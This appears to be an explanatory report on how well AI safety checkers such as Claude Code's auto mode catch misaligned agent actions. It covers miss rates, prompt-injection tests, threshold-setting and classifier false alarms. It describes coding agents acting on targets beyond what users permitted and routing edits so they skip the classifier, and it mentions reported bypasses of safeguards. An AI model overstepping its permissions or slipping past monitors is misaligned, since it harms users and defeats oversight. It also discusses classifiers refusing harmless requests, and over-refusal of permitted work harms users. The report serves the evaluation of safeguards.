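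Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions, and the changes Anthropic made in response cut auto mode's overall miss rate from 12 to 7 percent. Those totals include attacks Anthropic had seen. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the updated auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12 percent, the new rate would be 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02, or just under 8 percent, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unseen attacks. Neither company reports how the changes affected false alarms, and *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research's account of the pilot, gives no error rates or sample sizes.

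Apollo raises a problem that affects any count of misses. A checker can block a risky change when the agent first writes it, or wait until the agent tries to run or publish it. Blocking early stops work that might never have done harm, but waiting leaves fewer chances to step in. If the checker accepts a dangerous script and then blocks its execution, that is a miss when counting single actions but not when counting harmful outcomes. Anyone publishing a miss rate needs to specify which they counted.

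Trajectory Labs tested attacks that plant instructions in outside content. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. Repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 720. If each scenario counts only once, the results rule out success rates above about 4 percent. The limit would be about 0.4 percent if all 720 attempts were independent.

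A more serious problem is that the classifier had almost nothing to catch. With auto mode off, attacks against Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average only 0.09 percent of the time. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The result is good news about the combined system, but it can't establish the checker's miss rate, because the agents themselves ignored nearly all the planted instructions. The checker in OpenAI's Codex had more to catch. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review, so Auto-review stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. Later in August, Willison (2026) relayed a security researcher's claim to have found an attack that usually gets past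 auto mode, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

Anthropic also had a model re-grade sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not miss rates. Users also choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

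### The independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently of Anthropic and found far higher error rates. The researchers wrote 128 requests for four kinds of routine maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing stored files. Each request came with a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated containers and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus then compared each action with the list. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

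| | Misaligned: blocked | Misaligned: missed | Miss rate | Good: allowed | Good: rejected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 27 | 115 | 81.0% | 89 | 22 | 19.8% |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 27 | 64 | 70.3% | 47 | 22 | 31.9% |
| 93 that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0 | 0% |

The 95 percent interval for the overall miss rate is 74 to 87 percent. Ji and colleagues calculated it by resampling whole requests, because actions from the same request tend to go wrong together.

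The 93 actions that skipped the classifier were edits to files inside the project. They account for 44 percent of the misses, but excluding them only lowers the miss rate from 81 to 70 percent, because the classifier also allowed most of the misaligned actions it examined. The skipped actions account for about 11 of the 64 points between this test's miss rate and Anthropic's 17 percent, and the other 53 come from actions that the classifier examined.

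Vague wording does not seem to explain those 53 points. The researchers varied how explicit the user's wording was, from "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a" to a remark that the job "could use attention". Over all actions, the miss rate was 80.8 percent for the most explicit wording, 72.7 percent for the second most explicit, which was the lowest rate, and 87.8 percent for the vaguest. Ji and colleagues draw no conclusion from this pattern, and the test was too small to detect a modest effect.

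The environment is a better candidate, because every permitted target in it has close neighbours. For example, the agent may act on job-dev-4812-a but must leave job-dev-4812-s alone. Ji and colleagues argue that the classifier can't tell whether the user authorised a specific target without knowledge of the environment, which auto mode's design withholds. This is plausible, but the test has no version without near neighbours and none in which the classifier could read the tool results. It therefore can't show how much of the 53 points comes from ambiguous targets, missing evidence or ordinary errors of judgement. The samples also differ, because Anthropic's 52 actions were ones that people had noticed, whereas Ji and colleagues counted every departure from the permitted list.

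The share of actions that skipped the classifier partly reflects how the researchers built the containers. They kept the records of jobs and stored objects in files inside the project, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it edited those files directly. Clearing stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and 49 of those 78 came from such edits. In an ordinary software project, changing a list of jobs in a text file may not cancel anything. But some teams do control live systems through project files, and for them the unchecked edits are a real gap. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a later version of Claude Code in the autumn, and edits inside the working directory still skipped the classifier.

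The classifier became stricter when the stakes were higher, but not much more accurate. For requests about production systems and other high-impact targets, misses fell from 88.1 to 74.7 percent, while false alarms rose from 9.2 to 34.8 percent. Some of the false alarms are the same refusal counted several times, because the agent retried blocked restarts one by one. The paper also reports more misses for actions on a single target (94.4 percent, interval 83.3–100) than for sweeping ones (77.6 percent, interval 65.6–88.9). The two intervals overlap, although the paper describes them as not overlapping, and the mix of tasks differed between the groups.

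Auto mode raised the share of whole tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7 to 32.8 percent, or four more tasks out of 128. The 81 percent shows how the checker performs when permission depends on facts that it can't see, and Ji and colleagues warn against reading it as auto mode's miss rate in everyday use. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark of how often coding agents overstep under such underspecified instructions, which measures the base rate of overstepping rather than the checker's performance.

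### Whether checkers honour permission

If missing evidence causes many of these misses, a checker that receives the evidence should do much better. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the evidence to eight checkers, which did not include auto mode. Each of their 50 scenarios presents one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. The evidence permits the operation in two contexts, for instance through an active delegation, and doesn't in the other two, for instance because someone has revoked the delegation. A checker that always accepts or always rejects therefore gets half of the cases wrong. Three security experts independently labelled the 200 cases and all agreed on 186.

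Two of the eight checkers, running on Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, were right on all 160 test cases. Three others accepted 6 to 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and rejected 8 to 15 of the 80 permitted ones. Qwen3Guard, a harmful-content filter included as a control, accepted 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, so a checker trained to recognise harmful content may be little use for judging permission. The perfect scores suggest that some current models can follow a written permission if they are shown it. However, the scenarios are tidier than a long coding session, so the contrast with the stress test is weak evidence at best.

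The researchers also gave three of the models 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control software and treated the software's own decisions as correct. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly accepted 1 of 448 forbidden requests and rejected 10 of 767 permitted ones. Safeguard, which made no errors on the first test, accepted 12 forbidden requests and rejected 174 permitted ones, a false-alarm rate of nearly 23 percent.

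Some apparent catches were failed reviews. When the researchers asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to set out its findings in a structured form, the system could not read most of the answers and blocked the operation each time. In one run the system blocked all 80 forbidden operations, 22 because the model denied them and 58 because of formatting failures. It let through only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. After the researchers forced the output into a valid format, the model still stopped all 80 forbidden operations and let through 71 of the permitted ones. A test that counts only blocked forbidden operations would have scored the two versions equally, so a test log should record unusable verdicts separately.

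As a second checker reviewing everything that Qwen3.5-27B had accepted, Safeguard caught the one remaining miss but vetoed 171 more permitted requests. Jing and colleagues recommend choosing a fixed list of permitted requests in advance and checking after every change that each one still passes. The total number that pass can hide new rejections, because some permitted requests may start passing while others stop. This happened in five of six comparisons between the plainest form of review and the repaired format.

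### Auditing accepted outputs

Test sets go out of date as users and agents change. Anthropic measured auto mode's false alarms on its own employees, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November 2026 auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. In live use, operators tend to learn of false alarms because a user whose work the checker blocks may complain or override it. A miss looks like any other accepted output until it causes damage, and often nobody traces the damage back to it. An operator can therefore estimate misses only by having people judge a sample of accepted outputs.

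Labelling a uniform random sample is simplest, but most of the labels go to outputs that are plainly fine. Sampling by the checker's score, with extra labels for outputs the checker only just accepted, is more efficient. If the checker answers yes or no, the probability the model gave to "yes" can usually serve as the score. To keep the estimate unbiased, the auditor weights each labelled output by the number of outputs it stands for.

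For example, the checker accepted 8,950 of the 10,000 outputs counted earlier. The scores and audit results here are invented.

| Checker's score | Accepted outputs | Labelled | Misaligned outputs found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the threshold | 450 | 225 (1 in 2) | 32 | 64 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 150 (1 in 10) | 3 | 30 |
| Low | 7,000 | 350 (1 in 20) | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 8,950 | 725 | 36 | 114 |

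The estimate is 114 misses, or 1.3 percent of what the system released, with a standard error of about 26. A uniform sample would need about 1,240 labels to be as precise. To calculate the miss rate, *β*, the auditor also has to sample the rejected outputs and estimate how many were misaligned. If 385 were, *β* is 114 / (114 + 385), or about 23 percent.

Low-scoring outputs are worth auditing even though labeling 350 of them revealed only one miss. That miss represents an estimated 20 among all low-scoring outputs, with an interval from about 1 to 111. These are cases where the checker is confidently wrong, perhaps because it misread a user's consent, and no other part of the audit would reveal them.

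Even without scores, auto mode's two stages divide the accepted actions into those the first stage passed and those it flagged but the second stage released. On the March figures, the second group was about 8 percent of ordinary calls. If the 52 overeager actions are representative, this group contains about three fifths of the classifier's misses, so it should get the most labels. The actions that never reached the classifier have no verdict, and the auditor has to sample them separately.

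Auditors need more information than the checker had, including tool results and the state of the environment, or they will repeat its mistakes. They should also work without knowing its verdict. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of security rules in CLAUDE.md files, two people independently labelled 180 items to audit a classifier that sorted those rules. After the items were weighted to match the full collection, the classifier's estimated recall on security-relevant items was 67 percent (interval 52 to 87), so it could have missed from 13 to 48 percent of them.

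Auditors need much larger samples when misses are rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 accepted outputs is misaligned, an auditor has to label a uniform random sample of about 3,000 accepted outputs and find none misaligned.

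## Setting the threshold from base rates and costs

The error rates *α* and *β* describe a checker, but what it does for a deployment also depends on the base rate, *m*. For a single check with no retry, the checker accepts a share *s* of all outputs, and the misses among them are a share *mβ* of all outputs. It rejects the remaining 1 − *s*, of which (1 − *m*)*α* are false alarms. Dividing gives:

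misaligned share of released outputs = *mβ* / *s*

false-alarm share of rejections = (1 − *m*)*α* / (1 − *s*)

The table applies these formulas to one million outputs with *α* = 0.4 percent and *β* = 17 percent, the March 2026 figures for auto mode. Anthropic measured the two rates on different datasets, so the example is only illustrative.

| Base rate | Misses | Misaligned share of released outputs | Correct rejections | False alarms | False-alarm share of rejections |
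|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17,000 | 1.9% | 83,000 | 3,600 | 4% |
| 1% | 1,700 | 0.17% | 8,300 | 3,960 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 170 | 0.017% | 830 | 3,996 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 17 | 0.0017% | 83 | 4,000 | 98% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because most outputs are good in every row. Correct rejections become rarer, so false alarms make up a larger share of all rejections. In the lower three rows, the veto cuts the misaligned share of released outputs to roughly a sixth of the base rate. A very low share doesn't by itself show that the checker works, because at a base rate of 0.01 percent, a system with no checker would already release 99.99 percent good outputs.

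### The base-rate fallacy

When bad outputs are rare, a checker that wrongly rejects only 0.4 percent of good outputs can still be wrong in a much larger share of its rejections. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of it for security software. The paper begins with a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of having it.

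Axelsson imagines a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms a day, so even if it caught both intrusions, only 2 percent of its alarms would be real. At one in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson requires this last rate because he expects a security officer who keeps finding nothing to start ignoring the alarms. He acknowledges that his base rates are subjective.

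His requirement makes sense when a person has to investigate every alarm. An automatic veto doesn't depend on an investigator's patience, though users who can override it may learn to do so by habit. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting before responding to a signal, as a middle way between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. But a checker can wait for more signals only if it holds back the pending action.

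Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, object to judging detectors by their false-alarm rates. They compare expected costs, which also depend on how often intrusions occur and how much each kind of error costs. One of their examples uses a simulated military network with 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions and assumes that a miss costs as much as 500 false alarms. The best setting of one detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.015 percent and catches 72 percent of intrusions. About three quarters of its alarms would be false, but responding to all of them still has the lowest expected cost. That cost is about 0.009 times the cost of a false alarm per session, compared with 0.033 if the operator ignored every alarm.

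In the case of a veto, Ulvila and Gaffney have the better argument. We can't tell whether a veto is worth having from the share of its rejections that are false alarms, which shows only how often users will be right to complain about a rejection.

### The ROC curve

Many checkers score each output, and the system rejects any output that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold reduces *β*, the share of misaligned outputs missed, but raises *α*, the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of misaligned outputs caught, 1 − *β*, against *α* for every threshold. It runs from the point where the checker rejects nothing to the point where it rejects everything, and a checker that guesses at random lies on the straight line between them.

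*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the trade-off with mammograms. Suppose that a radiologist who orders further tests whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5 percent catches 80 percent of cancers and raises a false alarm for 20 percent of healthy women, and that lowering the threshold to 2 percent raises these figures to 95 and 50 percent. Choosing between the thresholds requires knowing how common cancer is and how harmful each error would be.

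A common summary of the curve is the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen misaligned output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Ulvila and Gaffney reject it as a basis for choosing a detector because it covers thresholds the operator would never use and leaves out costs and base rates.

Auto mode's two-stage pipeline gives two points on such a plot. The first stage alone catches 93.4 percent of the overeager actions with a false-alarm rate of 8.5 percent, while the full pipeline catches 83 percent with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent. The line between the two points has a slope of 10.4/8.1, or about 1.28.

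A developer can reach any point on that line by randomly choosing one of the two settings for each output. Axelsson uses the line to test new checkers, though he doesn't recommend building one that switches at random. For instance, a third version of auto mode with a false-alarm rate of 4 percent would have to miss fewer than 12.4 percent of overeager actions to beat random switching between the existing settings.

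### Deriving the threshold

The best threshold follows from comparing what acceptance and rejection would cost for outputs with the same score. The likelihood ratio of a score, *L*, is how many times more likely a misaligned output is to receive that score than a good output is. Among outputs with the score, the misaligned and good ones are therefore in the proportion *mL* to (1 − *m*). Accepting them all costs *mL* times the cost of a miss, and rejecting them all costs (1 − *m*) times the cost of a false alarm. The checker should reject when acceptance would cost more:

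*L* > (1 − *m*) × cost of a false alarm / (*m* × cost of a miss)

The cost of each error is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one. If the system regenerates after a veto, both costs depend on the next output, so the best threshold changes.

The rule can also be applied on an ROC plot. Provost and Fawcett show in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that settings with equal expected cost lie on a straight line whose slope is the right-hand side of the rule. The slope of a smooth ROC curve at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio there, as Swets and colleagues explain. A developer should therefore lower the threshold until the curve is no steeper than the equal-cost lines, because lowering it further would add more expected cost through false alarms than the additional catches would remove.

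The rule is simpler if the checker's score is a reliable probability that the output is misaligned. If a miss is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, the checker should reject the output when that probability exceeds 1/(1 + *R*). The formula omits the base rate because the probability already reflects it.

This threshold can be far below one half. Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In his example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of it. Refusing a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds about 34 percent, and a $1,000 payment if it exceeds about 4 percent.

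### A reversible edit and an irreversible deletion

As with payments, the harm from a missed error depends on the action. In an invented example, a false alarm causes a one-minute delay, and 1 percent of an agent's file edits and 1 percent of its deletions are misaligned. A bad edit to a file under version control takes five minutes to find and undo. A bad deletion destroys data with no backup, which the operator values at 10,000 minutes of work.

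| | Reversible edit | Irreversible deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss, in false alarms (*R*) | 5 | 10,000 |
| Reject if *L* exceeds | 19.8 | 0.0099 |
| Reject if the chance of misalignment exceeds | 16.7% | 0.01% |

The checker should allow an edit unless there is substantial evidence against it, but it should reject a deletion unless the deletion's score is at least 101 times as common among good deletions as among misaligned ones. Auto mode has a similar default against anything the agent chose for itself.

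To save time, Anthropic doesn't check edits inside the project at all. Under the invented figures, a checker with auto mode's error rates would stop 83 bad edits in 10,000, saving 415 minutes, and raise about 40 false alarms, wasting 40 minutes. The net saving is a little over two seconds per edit, so a check that adds more delay than that isn't worth running. This calculation assumes that users find and undo bad edits, so it doesn't hold for projects whose files control live systems.

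By contrast, the operator should reject deletions even when the checker accepts them. A deletion that the full pipeline accepts still has a 0.17 percent chance of being misaligned. At 10,000 minutes per miss, the expected loss from accepting it is about 17 minutes, compared with one minute for rejecting it.

Ulvila and Gaffney find the same kind of limit for intrusion detectors. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, their example detector is worth following only at base rates between 0.0000067 and 0.71 percent. At lower base rates, the operator should ignore every alarm, and at higher ones, treat every session as an intrusion. The next table gives the equivalent limits for auto mode's two settings, in terms of *R*.

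| Base rate | Accept everything | Use both stages | Use the first stage alone | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | *R* below 0.5 | 0.5 to 77 | 77 to 1,370 | above 1,370 |
| 0.1% | below 4.8 | 4.8 to 780 | 780 to 13,900 | above 13,900 |
| 0.01% | below 48 | 48 to 7,800 | 7,800 to 139,000 | above 139,000 |

In practice, rejecting everything means that every action of that kind goes to a person or requires an explicit instruction. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, but most of the paid testers in its August study did not review carefully.

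### Safety margins

A developer who expects misses to be very harmful may deliberately reject outputs that are probably good. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The company's cybersecurity classifiers, which examine requests as well as outputs, block some material that Anthropic knows is probably benign, so that harmful material is less likely to get past them. Anthropic set a larger margin for the model Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

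The threshold rule produces such a margin whenever *R* is large. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the checker should reject any output with a probability of being bad of about 0.1 percent or more, even though about 999 in every 1,000 rejections at that threshold will be false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies a similar margin for biology on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic.

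Anthropic gives another reason for the margin that the simple rule omits. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier's boundary, so with a wide margin the material they reach is probably still harmless. The rule assumes that the distribution of misaligned outputs' scores stays the same, but an attacker tries to lower the scores of harmful outputs. A margin gives some protection against small shifts in score, but none against an attack that makes a plainly harmful output look safe.

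A developer can shrink the margin by raising the threshold, which causes more misses, or by improving the checker's ROC curve. Anthropic attributes its later reduction of the biology margin to a better classifier. It checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful material but published no miss rates, so outsiders can't tell whether misses also rose.

### An unknown and shifting base rate

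An operator rarely knows *m*, but can estimate it from the share of outputs that the checker rejects, *r*. Rearranging the formula for the acceptance probability gives:

*m* = (*r* − *α*) / (1 − *α* − *β*)

With auto mode's error rates, a rejection rate of 1.2 percent would imply a base rate of about 1 percent. This way of estimating the base rate fails when misalignment is rare, because almost all rejections are then false alarms. For example, if the checker rejects 0.41 percent of outputs and the true false-alarm rate, *α*, is between 0.3 and 0.5 percent, the base rate, *m*, could be anything from zero to about 0.13 percent. In that case, the operator has to rely on labelled audits.

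An approximate slope may be enough. Provost and Fawcett suggest calculating the range of slopes that the plausible costs and base rates allow, then checking whether the best setting changes within it. Suppose *m* is between 0.1 and 1 percent and a miss is 10 to 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The slope is then between 2 and 100, and auto mode should use both stages throughout that range. If a miss might be 1,000 times as bad, the first stage alone could be better, and the operator needs a better estimate of that ratio before choosing.

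When the base rate changes, the operator also has to adjust the checker's probabilities. Elkan proves a formula for this, which is simplest in odds, the chance that an output is misaligned divided by the chance that it is good. The operator multiplies each output's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. In the benchmark by Ning and colleagues, for example, 44 percent of the steps were misaligned. If a checker gave accurate probabilities there, an output it scored at 50 percent would have only about a 1.3 percent chance of being misaligned in a deployment where 1 percent of outputs are misaligned.

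The correction assumes that only the proportions have changed. That is unlikely with a new generator, so the developer has to measure *β* again after switching to one.

Base rates also differ between prompts, and the best setting for the average rate can be wrong for every prompt. Suppose the generator produces misaligned outputs half the time on 2 percent of prompts and 0.01 percent of the time on the rest, which averages about 1 percent. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, auto mode's first stage alone would be the best setting for a uniform base rate of 1 percent. But here the operator should use both stages on the low-risk prompts and reject every output on the high-risk ones. A checker that reads the prompt can account for some of this difference in its score if it can recognise which prompts are high-risk.

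### The disputed cost of a catastrophe

Ulvila and Gaffney explain how an organisation can estimate costs from its own experience. The cost of a false alarm includes the time spent responding and the disruption to users, and the cost of a miss includes the damage and the work of repairing it. Estimating costs this way is practical for frequent errors, but an organisation will have few records of rare disasters, which can still account for most of the average cost.

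Suppose that a typical miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, but a few misses are disasters as bad as 10 million. If one miss in 10,000 is disastrous, the average miss is as bad as about 1,010 false alarms. If only one in a million is, the average miss is as bad as 20. The best threshold differs by a factor of about 50 between these cases, but ordinary testing can't settle which rate to use, because an operator would need to examine roughly 30,000 misses without finding a disaster to rule out the higher rate with 95 percent confidence.

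People also disagree about how to value the harm, and those who set the threshold may not bear its consequences. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that medical decision makers are often unaware of how they weigh the two errors, or unable or reluctant to state it. Their thresholds still imply a weighting. If 1 percent of actions are misaligned, for example, running both stages of auto mode instead of only the first makes sense only if a miss does less harm than 77 false alarms. Publishing this ratio would let users and other affected people dispute it.

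A developer who can't defend any particular ratio can set a limit on one kind of error and minimise the other. Provost and Fawcett describe the usual version, the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which caps the false-alarm rate and then catches as many bad cases as possible. For a dangerous action, it would make more sense to cap the miss rate and accept the resulting false alarms. Someone still has to choose the cap, but they don't have to estimate how much harm a disaster would do.

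### Scores that are not reliable probabilities

A checker's estimate of a 2 percent chance of misalignment may be wrong even if the checker ranks outputs well. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier, tends to give probabilities too close to zero or one but usually ranks cases correctly. He recommends finding the threshold empirically for such scores. For a veto, this means measuring *α* and *β* on labelled outputs at each candidate threshold, then choosing the one that minimizes (1 − *m*)*α* + *mβR*.

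Moving the threshold may not be enough if the checker is a poor model of what makes an output misaligned. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that the best classifier itself then depends on how much worse one kind of error is than another, and it favours giving the worse errors more weight in training. A checker trained for routine edits may therefore be a poor choice for deletions at any threshold.

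Reliable probabilities are hardest to establish where misses do the most harm. In the deletion example, the checker should reject any output whose probability of being misaligned is above about 0.01 percent. To confirm that outputs scored just below this level are misaligned less than once in 10,000 cases, an auditor would have to label about 30,000 of them and find none misaligned. Few developers will have that many labelled deletions, so a fixed rule that requires the user to name what the agent may delete is easier to justify than a finely tuned threshold.

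## What rejecting good outputs costs in use

Applying the threshold rule requires an estimate of the harm each false alarm does, which depends on what the system does after a rejection. The user may get no answer, a weaker answer or a late one. An agent may have to abandon its task halfway. Users who get too many false alarms may also switch the check off.

Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's safety classifiers, which judge users' requests as well as the model's outputs. This evidence shows how false alarms affect users, but it is not evidence about a veto that judges only finished outputs. For example, blocking a request avoids generating an answer, whereas a veto after generation discards a complete one.

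### Lost answers, weaker answers and extra work

Whether a user gets an answer after a false alarm can depend on one setting. Developers who build on Anthropic's Fable 5 can have flagged requests sent to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that developers must request this on every call, and a flagged call without the setting returns a refusal. Retry buttons and similar features often build their own calls, so they may omit the setting and return refusals even if the rest of the product handles false alarms well.

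A weaker answer is usually better than none, but one false alarm can also weaken the answers to many later requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a conversation that falls back from Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the false alarm comes on the fifth of 40 turns, the user may get 36 weaker answers instead of one. Switching back doesn't always help, because the flagged message stays in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause the switch.

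Changing models also repeats work. Providers normally store a conversation in processed form so the model doesn't have to reprocess it at each turn, but a different model can't use that copy. Anthropic usually charges 1.25 or 2 times its base input price for the new model to process and store the conversation, but for a fallback from Fable 5 it charged a tenth of the base price. For a 100,000-token conversation, the customer paid for the equivalent of 10,000 tokens instead of 125,000 or 200,000. The second model still has to process the conversation, so the discount shifts most of this cost to Anthropic.

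At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output appeared. For Opus 5 and 5.5, it now charges for some of these, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to requests blocked by the biology, distillation and frontier-model classifiers, which Anthropic describes as having its lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026. A user with a harmless biology question can therefore pay for both the blocked request and the weaker answer.

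False alarms can do more damage in agents, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If a classifier stops Fable 5 while it is writing a command for a tool, the unfinished command isn't valid code, and Bricken and colleagues warn developers to remove it before another model continues. In a team of agents, only the one that received the refusal switches to the weaker model, so a developer who assumes that the whole team has switched will misread the results.

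### Claude Fable 5, June to August 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Coverage was broadest in biology, where Anthropic deliberately blocked nearly everything, including questions that were almost certainly harmless.

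In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5 percent of sessions included a fallback. This is a share of sessions, not requests, and it includes correct rejections as well as false alarms. It also averages over very different users. Someone who used Fable 5 mainly for biology would have seen a fallback in nearly every session, while someone who used it for contracts might never have seen one.

Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card, the technical document published with the model, that one safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that these requests would visibly fall back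 to Opus 4.8, like those caught by the other safeguards.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's reasons for originally making the safeguard invisible. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic ship quickly with what it called "very few false positives".

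Hiding rejections makes it harder for someone to adjust a request until it passes, but it also makes each remaining false alarm more harmful. Users who don't know that an output was rejected can't rephrase the request, choose another model or complain, and they may rely on an answer that the system has deliberately weakened. Without complaints, the developer also loses one of its main ways of discovering false alarms.

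On June 12, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase.

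According to Anthropic, blocking this technique directly prevented little harm, because many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the one demonstration exploit in the report. A developer might still accept the extra false alarms. After one reported bypass, Anthropic had to withdraw its best public model for nearly three weeks, whereas a false alarm mostly affects the user who encounters it.

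On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, describing harmless uses in detail, and had asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data generated from the rules. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. If the new classifier catches as many harmful requests as the old one, at least 85 percent of the earlier biology fallbacks were false alarms.

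The remaining fallbacks now went to Opus 5, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, so each one probably also reduced answer quality less. The improvement mainly helped people with questions about lab results or biology coursework, and it gave healthcare professionals more support with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.2 still sends many cybersecurity and biology queries to weaker models, and affected teams can apply for adjusted safeguards.

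### Refusal rates and who bears them

The Fable 5 classifiers extend earlier work whose drawbacks Anthropic measured more fully. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first built a prototype that prioritized resistance to jailbreaks above all else. It refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Improved methods lowered the false-alarm rate to about 1.74 percent with the same coverage of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A version covering only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000.

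The researchers estimated from token prices that running that version's two classifiers on every exchange added 23.7 percent to the cost of computation, assuming that the classifiers read every prompt and answer in full. Generating a new answer for each of the 19 conversations in which an answer was wrongly rejected would have added roughly 0.4 percent.

Anthropic's next generation of classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the compute needed for checking to about 1 percent of the generator's by running a full classifier only on exchanges selected by a lightweight probe. The 1 percent is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to a generator that uses less compute. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. The classifiers scored real traffic without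 acting on it (a shadow deployment), so the trial could not measure how users would react to refusals.

Anthropic presents the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop in refusals of harmless queries, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The 0.38 percent figure is an increase in refused conversations under rules about chemical weapons. The 0.05 percent figure is a share of all queries under broader rules, and those queries weren't sorted into harmless and harmful. The researchers built their own version of the older design, which gives a fairer comparison.

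| System in *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Cost of checking (older design = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

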